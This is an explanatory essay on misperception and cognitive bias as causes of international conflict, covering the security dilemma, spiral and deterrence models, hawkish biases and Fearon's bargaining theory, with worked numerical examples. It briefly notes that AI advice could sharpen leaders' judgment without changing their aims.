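# Misperception and cognitive bias as explanations of international conflict

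## What a misperception is and why it might lead to war

A misperception is a false belief about another state or about the situation. Many political scientists and psychologists count misperception among the main causes of war. Leaders may strike first because they wrongly think a neighbour is about to attack, or try to conquer a neighbour they wrongly think is weak. Other scholars argue that most wars come from aims that both sides understand well enough but cannot reconcile. The political scientists Lindley and Schildkraut describe the field as divided over this question. Political psychologists and students of bureaucratic politics tend to stress error. Many realists, who explain policy by the power and interests of states, stress calculation, as do expected-utility theorists, who treat the choice to fight as a weighing of gains, losses and odds. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita wrote in 1981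 that the premeditation of war is "a rational process consisting of careful and deliberate calculations".

In *Psychology and Security*, the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether the hostility in a given dispute reflects a real conflict of interests or whether each side has partly created it by trying to make itself safe. The two can be hard to distinguish. Japanese leaders in the 1930s wanted to dominate Asia in large part because they expected a war with the West and needed raw materials to survive it, which suggests that fear helped create the conflict. Yet Jervis found it hard, even in retrospect, to think of anything that would have made Japan secure or changed its leaders' assumptions. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) argued more firmly that the mounting threats largely revealed an existing incompatibility, since Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up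 China and the United States preferred to fight rather than let Japan have it.

### Error, bias and ignorance

Some writers define misperception more broadly than others. In a 1988 article, Jervis included wrong inferences, wrong forecasts of consequences and wrong guesses about how others will react. Jack Levy, another political scientist, excluded wrong expectations about the future, though he allowed that they matter in their own right. His narrower definition has some merit, because a leader can read a rival correctly and still make a wrong forecast.

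A hypothetical example shows how the terms differ. A country moves 30,000 troops to its border for an exercise and has no plan to attack. The neighbouring country's defence minister must decide what to do.

- If cloud hides the border from her satellites, and she knows it, she is in plain ignorance: she lacks a fact and holds no false belief about it.
- If she sees the troops and concludes that an invasion is coming, she has a misperception.
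- She may have got there through a cognitive bias, a tendency to err in one direction that comes from how people process information. Perhaps the marching columns caught her attention and the neighbour's quiet decision to send its reservists home did not.
- Or she may have got there through a motivated bias, an error that serves a wish or a need of the person who makes it. She has promised parliament a larger army, and a looming invasion would justify the bill.
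- If she reads the exercise correctly, shells a depot anyway in the expectation that the neighbour will back down within a week, and gets a year of fighting, she has made a miscalculation.

A bias is a tendency and a misperception is a single belief, so either can occur without the other. A minister who always expects invasion will be right when one comes, and a careful minister can hold a false belief because a neighbouring country, or her own, lied to her. Van Evera's *What Were They Thinking?*, a set of lecture notes on national misperceptions, gives as much space to organisations as to psychology. Armed forces sometimes spread the idea that others are hostile or that conquest is easy, because such beliefs protect their budgets. Governments teach flattering national histories to get citizens to pay taxes and enlist. A leader who sincerely accepted these beliefs would be mistaken even if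 his own reasoning had no unusual flaw. Van Evera concedes that the theory about armed forces does not apply to many of them, and perhaps not to most.

Motivated bias is the hardest of these to establish because it requires evidence of what someone needed to believe. Jervis suggested looking for leaders who despair of diplomacy and expect the military balance to turn against them. They may exaggerate their chances of winning a war now, because the alternative is to admit that they have no way out. He interpreted American planning for Iraq similarly, arguing that officials who felt highly threatened in 2002 and early 2003 could not let themselves see that an occupation would be long and costly.

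### Levy's classification and the routes to war

The psychologist White, whose *Nobody Wanted War* appeared in 1968, listed six forms of misperception: a demonised enemy, a virile self-image, a moral self-image, selective inattention, absence of empathy and military overconfidence. Levy objected that the list mixes misperceptions with their causes, according to a page-by-page summary of his article on the blog *Knowledge Should Be Free* (2021). Absence of empathy, for example, is a reason why someone might misread a rival, whereas overconfidence is itself a misreading. In *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983), Levy instead sorted errors by what leaders get wrong. They can misjudge the capabilities or intentions of an adversary, or of third states that might join in. He did not treat errors about one's own strength as a separate category, because military strength is only meaningful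 relative to an opponent's.

Misperception leads most directly to war when leaders underrate an adversary's capabilities. Leaders seldom start wars they expect to lose, and the prospect of a quick victory removes a strong reason for holding back. That prospect is not enough on its own, since the expected gains must also outweigh the expected losses. Levy criticized the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who attributed most wars to disagreement about relative strength, for leaving out the value of what is at stake and the means short of war, such as economic pressure, that might secure it. Overrating an adversary can also lead to war. The frightened government may arm, and the rival may see the new weapons as a threat and arm in turn. Or the government may make concessions, which lead the rival to conclude that it is unwilling to fight and to demand more.

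Levy considers exaggerating a rival's hostility the most common misperception. It encourages worst-case inference, in which leaders treat an ambiguous act as if the most hostile explanation were true, and in a crisis it can make a first strike look like self-defence. Scholars who think this error is typical favour the spiral model, in which states that want only security frighten each other into conflict. Leaders who make the opposite error usually underrate a rival's resolve. They issue a demand and wrongly expect the other side to give in, or they fail to prepare and to deter. The deterrence model focuses on an aggressor who underrates a defender's resolve. Jervis added a complication that later writers could have explored further. After an unpleasant surprise, officials usually conclude that they misread the rival's motives, when they may have misread the circumstances it faced.

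Misjudging what third states will do can lead to war because the odds of victory depend on who joins. A government is more likely to attack if it expects other states to stay out or wrongly counts on an ally to join. In the best-known case, German leaders in July 1914 expected Britain to stay neutral. Levy identified this kind of mistake, military overconfidence and underestimating a war's costs as the errors most likely to cause war through miscalculation, because they directly affect leaders' calculations in a crisis.

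The same errors can also keep the peace. A government that overrates a neighbour's army may decide against a war it would have won, and Levy observed in a footnote that a government that underrates a rival's hostility may make friendly gestures that calm the rival down. Van Evera mentions states that are insecure without knowing it and so refrain from wars they might otherwise start, but he still thinks misperception more often raises the risk of war. He may well be right, but this is hard to check because scholars study conflicts far more than they study quiet relationships. Jervis suspected that harmony between states owes more to routine and constraint than to accurate perception. If so, finding serious errors before a war is weaker evidence that misperception caused it than it seems, since a similar search through the records of a peaceful decade might find just as many.

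### Judging a belief by the facts or by the evidence

A historian can call a belief mistaken because it contradicts the facts as they later became known, or because it was not a reasonable inference from the evidence available at the time. Applying these two standards to the same belief can lead to very different conclusions, as an American intelligence judgment from 1962 shows.

On 19 September 1962, the United States Intelligence Board issued Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. The analysts concluded that Moscow was unlikely to put medium- or intermediate-range ballistic missiles on the island. They reasoned that such a move would show far more willingness to raise the level of risk than the Soviet Union had shown so far, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. They believed the shipments were defensive, notably anti-aircraft missiles.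 But Khrushchev had already decided on the deployment between May and June, and nuclear missiles had begun to arrive in early September, according to an account from the Hoover Institution.

The September 1962 estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba was wrong, and the introduction to the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks it among the greatest blunders in the history of American intelligence. Sherman Kent, who headed the office responsible, wrote *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) to defend the reasoning behind it. Given what the analysts knew in mid-September, their inference was at least defensible, since the Soviet Union had a record of caution and the deliveries made sense as air defence. But Kent was defending his own office, and Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, found in his essay many of the traps that analysts fall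 into. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had also objected at the time, which shows that it was possible to reach the other conclusion.

But the fact that McCone was right does not show that he reasoned better. Jervis made this point using the example of Robert Vansittart, the senior British Foreign Office official who decided soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. Vansittart's view of Hitler was accurate, but it is unclear whether he had more evidence for it than the military officials who disagreed, or handled the evidence better. His own explanation was that he knew the Germans better.

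An unlikely event can still happen, so a failed forecast does not prove that the forecaster judged badly. If an analyst makes twenty independent forecasts at 90 percent, and events she rates that likely do happen nine times in ten, the chance that at least one forecast fails is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A historian who looks only at that failure will take it for a blunder. A single failure does carry some information. If one analyst had put the chance of missiles at one in ten and a colleague had put it at one in two, the arrival of the missiles should raise the odds in favour of the colleague's estimate over the analyst's by a factor of five. But one case cannot settle which of them judged well, and diplomacy rarely provides enough similar cases to do so.

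Losing a war is weak evidence of misjudgment, because a government may knowingly accept poor odds when it thinks peace would be nearly as bad as defeat. Levy cites a count in which the state that started the war lost it in 30 to 35 percent of interstate wars since 1816, but some of those states may have understood the risk. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its ships. Japan won, but a defeat would not have shown that its planners were deceived.

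Levy judges estimates of capabilities by both their accuracy and how leaders reached them. He counts a wrong estimate as a misperception if leaders ignored the uncertainties, if psychological, institutional or cultural factors distorted it, or if the error was too large to be explained by chance. No such rule works for intentions, because leaders often have no settled plan and act as events unfold. A rival who credits them with a grand design is then mistaken, even if they later do what he feared. Beliefs are also hard to establish, because officials say things for effect and some form their views afterwards to fit what they have done.

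A false belief is enough to show a misperception, but a claim of bias also needs evidence of how the person reached the belief, or a pattern of errors that lean the same way. Establishing either one does not show that the error caused a war. Jervis argued that Britain and France would have fought Hitler sooner if they had understood him. Levy warned that whatever brought on a crisis may also produce both an exaggerated fear and the pre-emptive strike that follows it.

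### How the question arose

The psychological tradition grew out of the early Cold War, when Americans were arguing over whether to meet Soviet moves with arms or conciliation. The answer seemed to depend on what Soviet leaders wanted. In 1962 Ole Holsti published a case study of belief systems and national images, and Roberta Wohlstetter published a book on the failure of American warning before Pearl Harbor. Holsti also wrote on John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, whose view of Soviet arms cuts in the mid-1950s became a stock example of a hostile reading of a partly cooperative act. Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) set out the errors states tend to make about each other's intentions, and his *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) became the standard work. The book drew on the psychology of the preceding decade, which had largely left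 emotion out. Jervis later called that a blinkered view of life and gave much more weight to a source of motivated bias, people's need to avoid painful choices between things they value.

People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. If an AI system reliably does what its user says, whether someone uses it to cause a catastrophe depends on that user's judgment and aims. A system that helps its user forecast, weigh evidence or understand an opponent may improve the user's judgment, but it has much less influence on the user's aims. So it matters a good deal whether leaders have mostly blundered into wars or mostly fought for things they wanted. If they mostly fought for things they wanted, better advice would prevent fewer wars, and it could help an aggressor. Jervis thought that Hitler would have been more dangerous if he had understood his adversaries.

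## How fear, suspicion and overconfidence could produce war

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up preparing to fight each other even if neither wants anything the other has. The usual explanation begins with the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another less secure. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with how people protect themselves at home. Someone who puts bars on her windows or moves to a safer neighbourhood does not threaten anyone else. States have fewer harmless options, because an army that can hold a border can often cross it too, and there is no world government to stop it.

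Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany's navy was an anti-British weapon, but the Royal Navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel. The Germans were aware of this threat, which the British often overlooked.

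Jervis compared the problem to Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, and all of them would rather eat stag than rabbit. But if one man runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who doubts his companions may therefore chase the rabbit himself, and if he voices his doubts, he gives them a reason to doubt him. For states, disarming together is like catching the stag, and being disarmed while others are armed is the worst outcome. In a British army memorandum of 1903, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. He concluded that it should after working out what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

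The dilemma is less severe for a state that could survive being cheated, because it can wait to see what its neighbours do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor show its intentions before acting. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by then, so its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in the internal affairs of smaller states. Jervis argued that the dilemma also eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one.

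States can frighten each other into an arms race even when none of them is biased or mistaken. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. But misperception can make the process much worse.

### How a spiral works

Suppose a government that wants only to keep what it has buys more tanks because it can't be sure of its neighbour's intentions. It has no plans to attack, and it assumes the neighbour knows this. The neighbour doesn't, and buys tanks of its own. The first government believes it has given the neighbour nothing to fear, so it concludes that the neighbour has hostile plans and buys more tanks. The neighbour reasons the same way about the first government's purchases.

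Much of the danger comes from leaders' assumption that their own peaceful aims are obvious. In 1950, as American troops in Korea advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still couldn't see what it had had to fear, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility. Jervis also cites Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defense, who recommended building up arms whenever Soviet intentions were in doubt. Perle reasoned that if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful, the only cost would be wasted money, but he left out the possibility that the buildup would frighten them.

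Leaders also pay more attention to dramatic events than to quiet ones. They readily notice new weapons and occupied territory, but the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression. Partly for this reason, Jervis, like Levy, thinks that leaders exaggerate a rival's hostility more often than they underestimate it.

Rising hostility doesn't prove that a spiral of misperception is at work. The historian Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted the Seven Years' War, and that Britain and France blundered into it by magnifying a trivial dispute. Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the beginning, and that the first moves were small only because each side expected to win easily. Even when a dispute starts out trivial, it may grow for reasons other than misperception. A government that has already committed money and prestige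 to a dispute may correctly judge that it would lose more by backing down now than it would have at the start.

Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complained that Jervis had never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and he distinguished three processes that call for different remedies. In one, which he calls a tragedy, a government knows that its arms will threaten others and expects a hostile response, but sees no other way to be safe. Nobody has misread anything, so a more accurate picture of the rival would not help much, though a change in circumstances, such as a more defensible border, might.

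The other two processes are blunders. Some governments threaten a rival because they believe that threats make others give in. When the rival becomes more hostile, they decide that the first threat was too mild and make a bigger one. Van Evera's examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II and the Japanese leader Tojo, and his remedy is for governments to learn that states more often resist threats than submit to them. Other governments injure a rival without meaning to, because they don't understand what it cares about. He interprets the American advance to the Yalu and Russian policy before the Crimean War this way. For this blunder, he recommends that governments study how the rival sees things and give up flattering histories of their own conduct towards it.

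### Worst-case inference in numbers

Worst-case inference can turn a moderate suspicion into near-certainty very quickly. Imagine an analyst who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a neighbouring state is hostile and a 70 percent chance that it only wants security. She believes that a hostile state would build up its forces in a given year with probability 0.9. But she also recognises that a security-seeking state might be afraid, and would build up with probability 0.6. The neighbour builds up. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is hostile is now

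(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

If a second build-up is as informative as the first, her estimate of the chance that her neighbour is hostile rises to 0.49, so she still thinks it is about as likely to be peaceful as hostile.

Her colleague also starts at 0.3, but he thinks a state that only wanted security would build up with probability 0.1. One build-up raises his probability that the neighbour is hostile to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79, and a second raises it to 0.97. The first analyst would need to see eleven build-ups in a row to become that confident. They disagree only about how a peaceful state behaves, and the colleague is more or less assuming that a peaceful neighbour would have nothing to fear. If he put the probability of a peaceful state building up at zero, a single build-up would make him certain that the neighbour was hostile.

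The second analyst may be right. If peaceful states seldom arm, then 0.97 is the correct answer and the first analyst is naive. But his position weakens as a spiral continues. If the second build-up came after the analysts' own country had armed in reply to the first, a peaceful neighbour would have had more reason to arm than before. If we raise the first analyst's figure for such a neighbour from 0.6 to 0.8, the second build-up moves her estimate only from 0.39 to 0.42. The rival's later moves are therefore weaker evidence of its original aims than its first one was, though people often treat them as stronger evidence. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis pointed out that people tend to count each new event as independent confirmation of what they believe, even though someone who started with different ideas would have interpreted it differently.

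### The deterrence model and the 1930s

In the deterrence model, concessions embolden an aggressor. When its opponents finally decide to resist, the aggressor doesn't believe them and goes too far. An MIT course handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, identifies two misperceptions in this sequence. The defenders wrongly expect concessions to improve the aggressor's behaviour, and the aggressor then wrongly expects the defenders not to carry out their threats.

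The standard case is the 1930s. The British believed that German hostility came largely from fear of encirclement, the kind of cause the spiral model would lead one to look for, and they tried to conciliate Hitler. He in turn underestimated them. In the summer of 1939 he doubted that Britain would fight. By September, according to Jervis, he expected Britain and France to fight but doubted that they would continue once Poland was defeated. In the spring of 1940 he expected Britain to make peace. This expectation had some basis, since the British cabinet spent two days that spring debating whether to open talks.

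The British were also too afraid of German bombers. They overestimated the damage each ton of bombs would do by a factor of 25, mostly by extrapolating from a few raids on London in the First World War. They also thought Germany had built its air force to destroy cities, when its main purpose was to support ground troops. Jervis considers the exaggerated fear a motivated bias, because it was useful to so many people. The Royal Air Force owed its existence as a separate service to the belief that strategic bombing worked. Appeasers could point to the terrible destruction a war would bring. Churchill and the other anti-appeasers could argue that such a large German air force showed aggressive intent and that Britain needed a bigger one.

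The 1930s fit the deterrence model less well than one might expect. Jervis thinks war would have come even if Hitler and his opponents had understood each other, because both sides preferred fighting to making the concessions peace required. He argues that the appeasers completely misread Hitler, but that the anti-appeasers failed to see that only war would stop him. The historian A. J. P. Taylor gave almost the only account in which Hitler could have been deterred, portraying him as an opportunist whom Western leaders misled by giving way.

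### Telling a frightened state from an aggressive one

The two models prescribe opposite policies. A government should offer reassurance and concessions to a frightened rival, because threats will make the rival more dangerous, but it should stand firm against an aggressor, because concessions will encourage it. Choosing the wrong policy can cause the war the government was trying to avoid.

Jervis argued that people who quarrel over the models mostly disagree about a particular state's intentions. Someone can think both models are sound and apply them to different rivals. Disputes about intentions are hard to settle. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis explained that a state's behaviour is rarely enough to reveal its motives, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. Archives would provide better evidence. If leaders were caught in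 a security dilemma, their private papers should show that they regretted the hostility, saw their own actions as defensive, and held back from agreements mainly because they feared being exploited.

Governments can't wait for the archives to open to learn a rival's intentions, and some have simply asked. The United States asked Stalin about his shortly after the Second World War, and British officials often discussed asking Hitler. Reading a rival's private messages would be more informative. The historian Robert Seton-Watson thought that the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet. But a rival that knew someone was reading its telegrams could fill them with lies, so they would no longer be believable.

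Even full access to the documents might not settle whether a leader's motive was offensive or defensive, because the answer can depend on how far back one traces his reasons. Jervis noted that recent scholarship indicates Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which makes his motive look offensive. But he seems to have cared about Berlin because he wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and to prop up the East German government, which makes his motive look defensive.

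Some states also have defensive motives but cannot be reassured. Jervis had Stalin in mind. Even if Stalin mainly wanted security, it is hard to imagine anything making him feel secure short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe and Soviet influence over much of the continent. He also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. Jervis calls a conflict "deep" when both sides would give up expansion in return for security but cannot make that deal because of fear, technology or the demands they make for their own safety. Conciliation would then be as risky as it is with an aggressor. A state therefore needs to know whether a fearful rival can be reassured before it tries conciliation.

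The MIT handout offers some more practical tests. Firmness is safest with an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is probing to see whether others have noticed. An aggressor that sincerely believes it is the injured party may be safer to appease. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, and when its gains would help it take more. These tests seem sensible, but they require a government to know how its rival sees itself, which it has usually misjudged.

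Jervis advised governments to choose policies that won't fail disastrously if their guess about a rival is wrong. He said they should combine threats and a visible willingness to fight with promises and a credible willingness to consider the other side's interests. He admitted that neither policymakers nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

### Biases that favour hawks

*Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) argues that leaders probably err towards suspicion more often than towards trust. Kahneman and Renshon first made the argument in a 2007 article for *Foreign Policy*. While listing the biases that psychologists had recently discovered, they noticed that nearly all of them would make a leader in a conflict more hostile and less willing to compromise. If a hawk and a dove were both advising that leader, the hawk's arguments would seem more persuasive than they deserved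 to.

The evidence that these biases exist comes mainly from experiments unrelated to war. Kahneman and Renshon inferred how each bias would affect a leader and offered these inferences as hypotheses.

The best known of these biases is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and neglect their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris asked people to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guess what the writers really thought. Readers assumed that the writers believed what they had written, even when the readers knew that someone else had assigned the position. A leader who makes this mistake will see a rival's new tanks as a sign of the rival's character, and won't ask what the rival was responding to.

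The error reverses when someone we dislike does something good. Daniel Heradstveit interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria, and found that they attributed their adversaries' hostile acts to character and their friendly acts to circumstances. This combination is worse than ordinary suspicion because it prevents people from learning. The suspicious colleague in the example above thinks that peaceful states rarely arm, so to be consistent he should cut his initial estimate of 0.3 to about 0.05 after a year without a build-up. If he instead attributes quiet years to circumstances such as a budget crisis, his estimate can go up but never down.

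Acheson's mistake about China is an example of the illusion of transparency, in which people overestimate how well others can see their thoughts and feelings. In experiments, negotiators have overestimated how well the other side understood their preferences, even when they had an incentive to hide those preferences. A peaceful leader with this bias won't see any need to reassure a rival, while a hostile one may feel exposed and try harder to deceive.

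Even if one side offers reassurance, the other may discount it because of who is offering. Kahneman and Renshon call this reactive devaluation. In one study, Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by the Israeli government lower when they thought it came from the Palestinians. Two governments could therefore reject terms that each would have accepted from a neutral party.

Other biases make fighting look more promising. People tend to overrate their abilities and their chances of success. Entrepreneurs who had started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, although only about a third of small businesses succeed. People also exaggerate how much their own actions affect outcomes, a bias called the illusion of control. For example, they are more willing to bet on a die when they roll it themselves. A general with this bias would focus on his own plan and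 overlook the enemy's.

Kahneman and Renshon believe that wars generally occur when each side thinks it is likely to win, or at least when the two sides' estimates add up to more than 100 percent. If one government puts its chances at 70 percent and its opponent puts its own at 60 percent, at least one of them is too optimistic. People are also too sure of their estimates in general. Jervis reported that when psychologists ask for a range that has a 90 percent chance of containing the right answer, most people's ranges contain it only about 75 percent of the time.

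The last of the main biases is a willingness to gamble when facing a loss. Most people would rather take a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for certain, although the average loss is the same. A government that is losing a war faces a similar choice between surrendering, which is a certain loss, and fighting on, which will probably make the loss worse but might not, and the bias leads it to fight on. The bias can also start wars if leaders believe they are already losing ground. Jervis argued that Japan in 1941 and China in 1950 both expected their position to erode drastically if they didn't fight, while American officials assumed that both countries could leave things as they were.

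Losses matter in negotiations too, because people weigh them more heavily than gains of the same size. If two countries each agree to scrap a tenth of their weapons, each will give its own cut more weight than the other's. People also get used to gains faster than to losses. A country that captures a province soon thinks of it as its own, while the country that lost it still considers it stolen. Both then feel that they stand to lose the province, and both may take large risks to keep it or get it back.

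Kahneman and Renshon also list a less familiar bias, pseudo-certainty, in which people facing a decision in several stages tend to neglect the chance that the later stages will never happen. In the 1970s, Israeli hawks opposed returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt because it would be valuable in a war. But the overall risk of defeat is the chance of war multiplied by the chance of losing if war breaks out. Suppose that keeping the Sinai meant a 50 percent chance of war and a 20 percent chance of losing any war that broke out, while returning it meant chances of 10 percent and 30 percent. Israel's overall risk of defeat would be 10 percent if it kept the Sinai and 3 percent if it returned it. Someone who considered only what would happen once war began would wrongly choose to keep it. Kahneman and Renshon take the decades of peace since then as strong evidence that the hawks were wrong, though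 returning the Sinai could also have been a risky bet that paid off.

### Biases that favour peace, and prudent suspicion

A post on the economics blog Econlib complained that Kahneman and Renshon had not asked whether each bias on their list could also favour doves. Some clearly could. Optimism can make a leader expect too much from negotiations, as Kahneman and Renshon acknowledged. Loss aversion, which makes concessions painful, might also make a satisfied government reluctant to risk what it has in a war. In a case that Kahneman and Renshon also mention, many politicians in the 1930s wrongly attributed Hitler's behaviour to the Treaty of Versailles rather than to his character, and so excused it. The exaggerated British fear of bombing also encouraged dovishness, at least among the appeasers.

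Jervis described another bias that can make war either more or less likely. People dislike admitting that a policy they favour has drawbacks. A leader preoccupied with the danger of war may persuade himself that retreating would do little harm, while one preoccupied with the harm of retreating may persuade himself that war is unlikely.

Kahneman and Renshon anticipated some of these objections. They claimed only that biases make hostile decisions more frequent. They said they had found no deep reason for the pattern and did not present it as a rule without exceptions, but they still thought it held well enough to restate in *Hawkish Biases and the Interdisciplinary Study of Conflict Decision-Making* (2017). Their defence is reasonable, but counting the biases on each side doesn't tell us much about their combined effect, because one strong bias towards peace could outweigh several weak ones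 towards war. To measure that effect, researchers have to test people on choices between force and compromise.

The other objection is that suspicion is often prudent. Kahneman and Renshon agreed that leaders have a duty to be wary of attractive offers from rivals they can't trust. They reserved the word "bias" for suspicion beyond what a knowledgeable but uninvolved observer would consider appropriate. But this observer is hypothetical, and historians disagree about what such a person would have thought.

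Judging a leader's beliefs is also different from judging her actions, because she can have good reason to arm against a neighbour she thinks is probably peaceful. Suppose that an attack by a hostile neighbour on an unprepared country would do ten times as much harm as provoking a peaceful neighbour by arming. Arming is then the better choice whenever the chance that the neighbour is hostile is higher than 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, so a leader who puts that chance at 30 percent should arm. The neighbour can see her new tanks but not her estimate, and may well arm in reply.

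## How wars can start without errors of reasoning

Prudent suspicion can explain an arms race between two peaceful states, but it doesn't by itself explain a war. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments about to fight over a province could avoid those losses by agreeing on roughly the division they expect the fighting to produce. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that any explanation of war has to account for why governments don't reach such an agreement. Showing that a leader thought fighting was worthwhile isn't enough, because some settlement should have looked better.

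Several familiar explanations of war don't show why states fail to reach a deal instead. The lack of a world government means that nothing stops states from fighting, but it doesn't explain why they would choose such an expensive way to settle a dispute. The security dilemma doesn't explain why two states that frighten each other can't strike a bargain. Fearon raised the same objection to the idea that states fight when each expects its gains to exceed its losses, because both sides can expect to gain from a war and still expect to gain more from a deal.

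### The bargaining range

Suppose countries A and B are disputing territory worth 100 to each of them. A war would cost each side 10, the winner would take everything, and A would win with probability 0.6. On average A would get 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B would get 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A should therefore accept any settlement that gives it 50 or more, and B should concede up to 70. The settlements between 50 and 70 are the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p, the prize is worth V and the two sides' costs are c_A and c_B, the range runs from

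pV − c_A to pV + c_B.

Its width is the combined cost of the war, 20 in this case, which is what the two sides save by not fighting.

If A were stronger, the range of acceptable settlements would move but not shrink. At a 90 percent chance of victory, A would insist on at least 80 and B would concede up to 100. B would do badly in a settlement, but better than it could expect to do by fighting. So an unequal balance of power doesn't produce a war on its own.

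The result holds only if leaders do not enjoy gambling with the survival of their states, and Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been an exception. A willingness to gamble when facing a loss, one of Kahneman and Renshon's hawkish biases, would also violate this assumption. The prize must be divisible too. Fearon thought it usually was, since governments can add money or link one issue to another. Princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. But Fearon conceded that domestic politics can rule out a compromise that is possible in principle. The rival candidates for the Spanish throne could have taken turns, for example, but probably nobody proposed this before the Franco-Prussian War.

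### When both sides expect to do well

The range can disappear if the two governments disagree about who would win. Suppose A believes its chance is 75 percent, while B believes A's chance is only 45 percent. A now wants at least 75 − 10 = 65, and B will offer at most 45 + 10 = 55. This is mutual optimism: both sides' estimates of success are so high that no settlement satisfies both. Writing p_A for A's estimate of its own chance and p_B for B's estimate of A's chance, the range disappears when

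p_A − p_B > (c_A + c_B) / V.

A deal is impossible only if the gap between the estimates exceeds the combined costs as a share of the prize. Here the gap is 30 percentage points and the costs are 20 percent of the prize, so there is no deal. If the estimates were 68 and 52 percent, A would want at least 58 percent of the prize and B would offer up to 62, so they could still settle.

This makes the condition for war stricter than Kahneman and Renshon's, which was that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent. In this example the estimates have to add up to more than 120 percent, or more than 180 percent if the war would cost each side 40. Disagreement about who will win is therefore a less plausible cause of a war that both sides know would be ruinous. If the two sides instead underestimate their own chances, the range of settlements both would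 accept widens. For example, if A put its chance at 45 percent and B put A's chance at 75 percent, they could settle on anything from 35 to 85.

Blainey attributed disagreements about relative strength to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". Fearon pointed out that this explanation relies on irrationality, and that there are others. War is complicated, so two competent general staffs may study the same facts and reach different conclusions. He counted this as a limit on human reasoning too, because perfectly rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Governments may also disagree because each has private information. One may know that its new artillery works, while the other has a secret promise of help from an ally. Each government's estimate is then reasonable given what it knows.

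Bias and private information can produce the same demand of 65 and offer of 55, but they call for different remedies. If bias led A's generals to their estimate of 75 percent, reviewing the evidence they already have could lower it. If the estimate instead reflects artillery that B doesn't know about, the generals have no error to correct. B has to learn about the artillery, so A must be willing to disclose it and able to convince B that it exists.

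### Why rivals can't simply tell each other

In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, but Japanese planners thought the outcome far less certain. Japan had offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria throughout the previous year, and the tsar's government had conceded little because it thought Japan wouldn't dare attack. The Japanese had better grounds for their estimate. Their intelligence service had given them a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their army. According to Fearon, they might have avoided the war by sharing this knowledge, but they had no good way to do it. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had said its army was excellent, and if the Japanese had explained how they planned to win, the plan might have stopped working.

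Weak states have the same reason as strong ones to claim strength, since both want a better deal. Fearon showed that if making a claim has no consequences of its own, a rival will generally make the same demand whatever it hears. Governments can make their claims more believable by taking a burdensome or risky step, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. But such a step is convincing only if a weaker state would be afraid to take it. Often the risk of war is what would deter the weaker state, so trying to clear up a misunderstanding can itself be dangerous.

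A government may also deliberately risk war. Suppose B holds the territory and can make A one final offer. A's army is either strong, with a 75 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 45 percent chance. A knows which, and B correctly thinks the two are equally likely, which makes A's overall chance 60 percent as before. B could offer 65, which even a strong A would accept, and keep 35 for itself. Or it could offer 35. A weak A would accept, leaving B with 65. A strong A would fight, and B could then expect 25 − 10 = 15. The low offer is worth 40 to B on average, compared with 35 for the high offer, so B makes it, knowing that there is an even chance of war. B would do the same whenever it put the chance that A was strong below 60 percent. If war follows, neither side has made an error of reasoning.

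This type of gamble can happen even when the two sides agree about military strength. In Fearon's version, they agree on the odds of winning, but the government making the demand doesn't know how much its rival minds the losses from fighting.

### Can rational states both stay optimistic?

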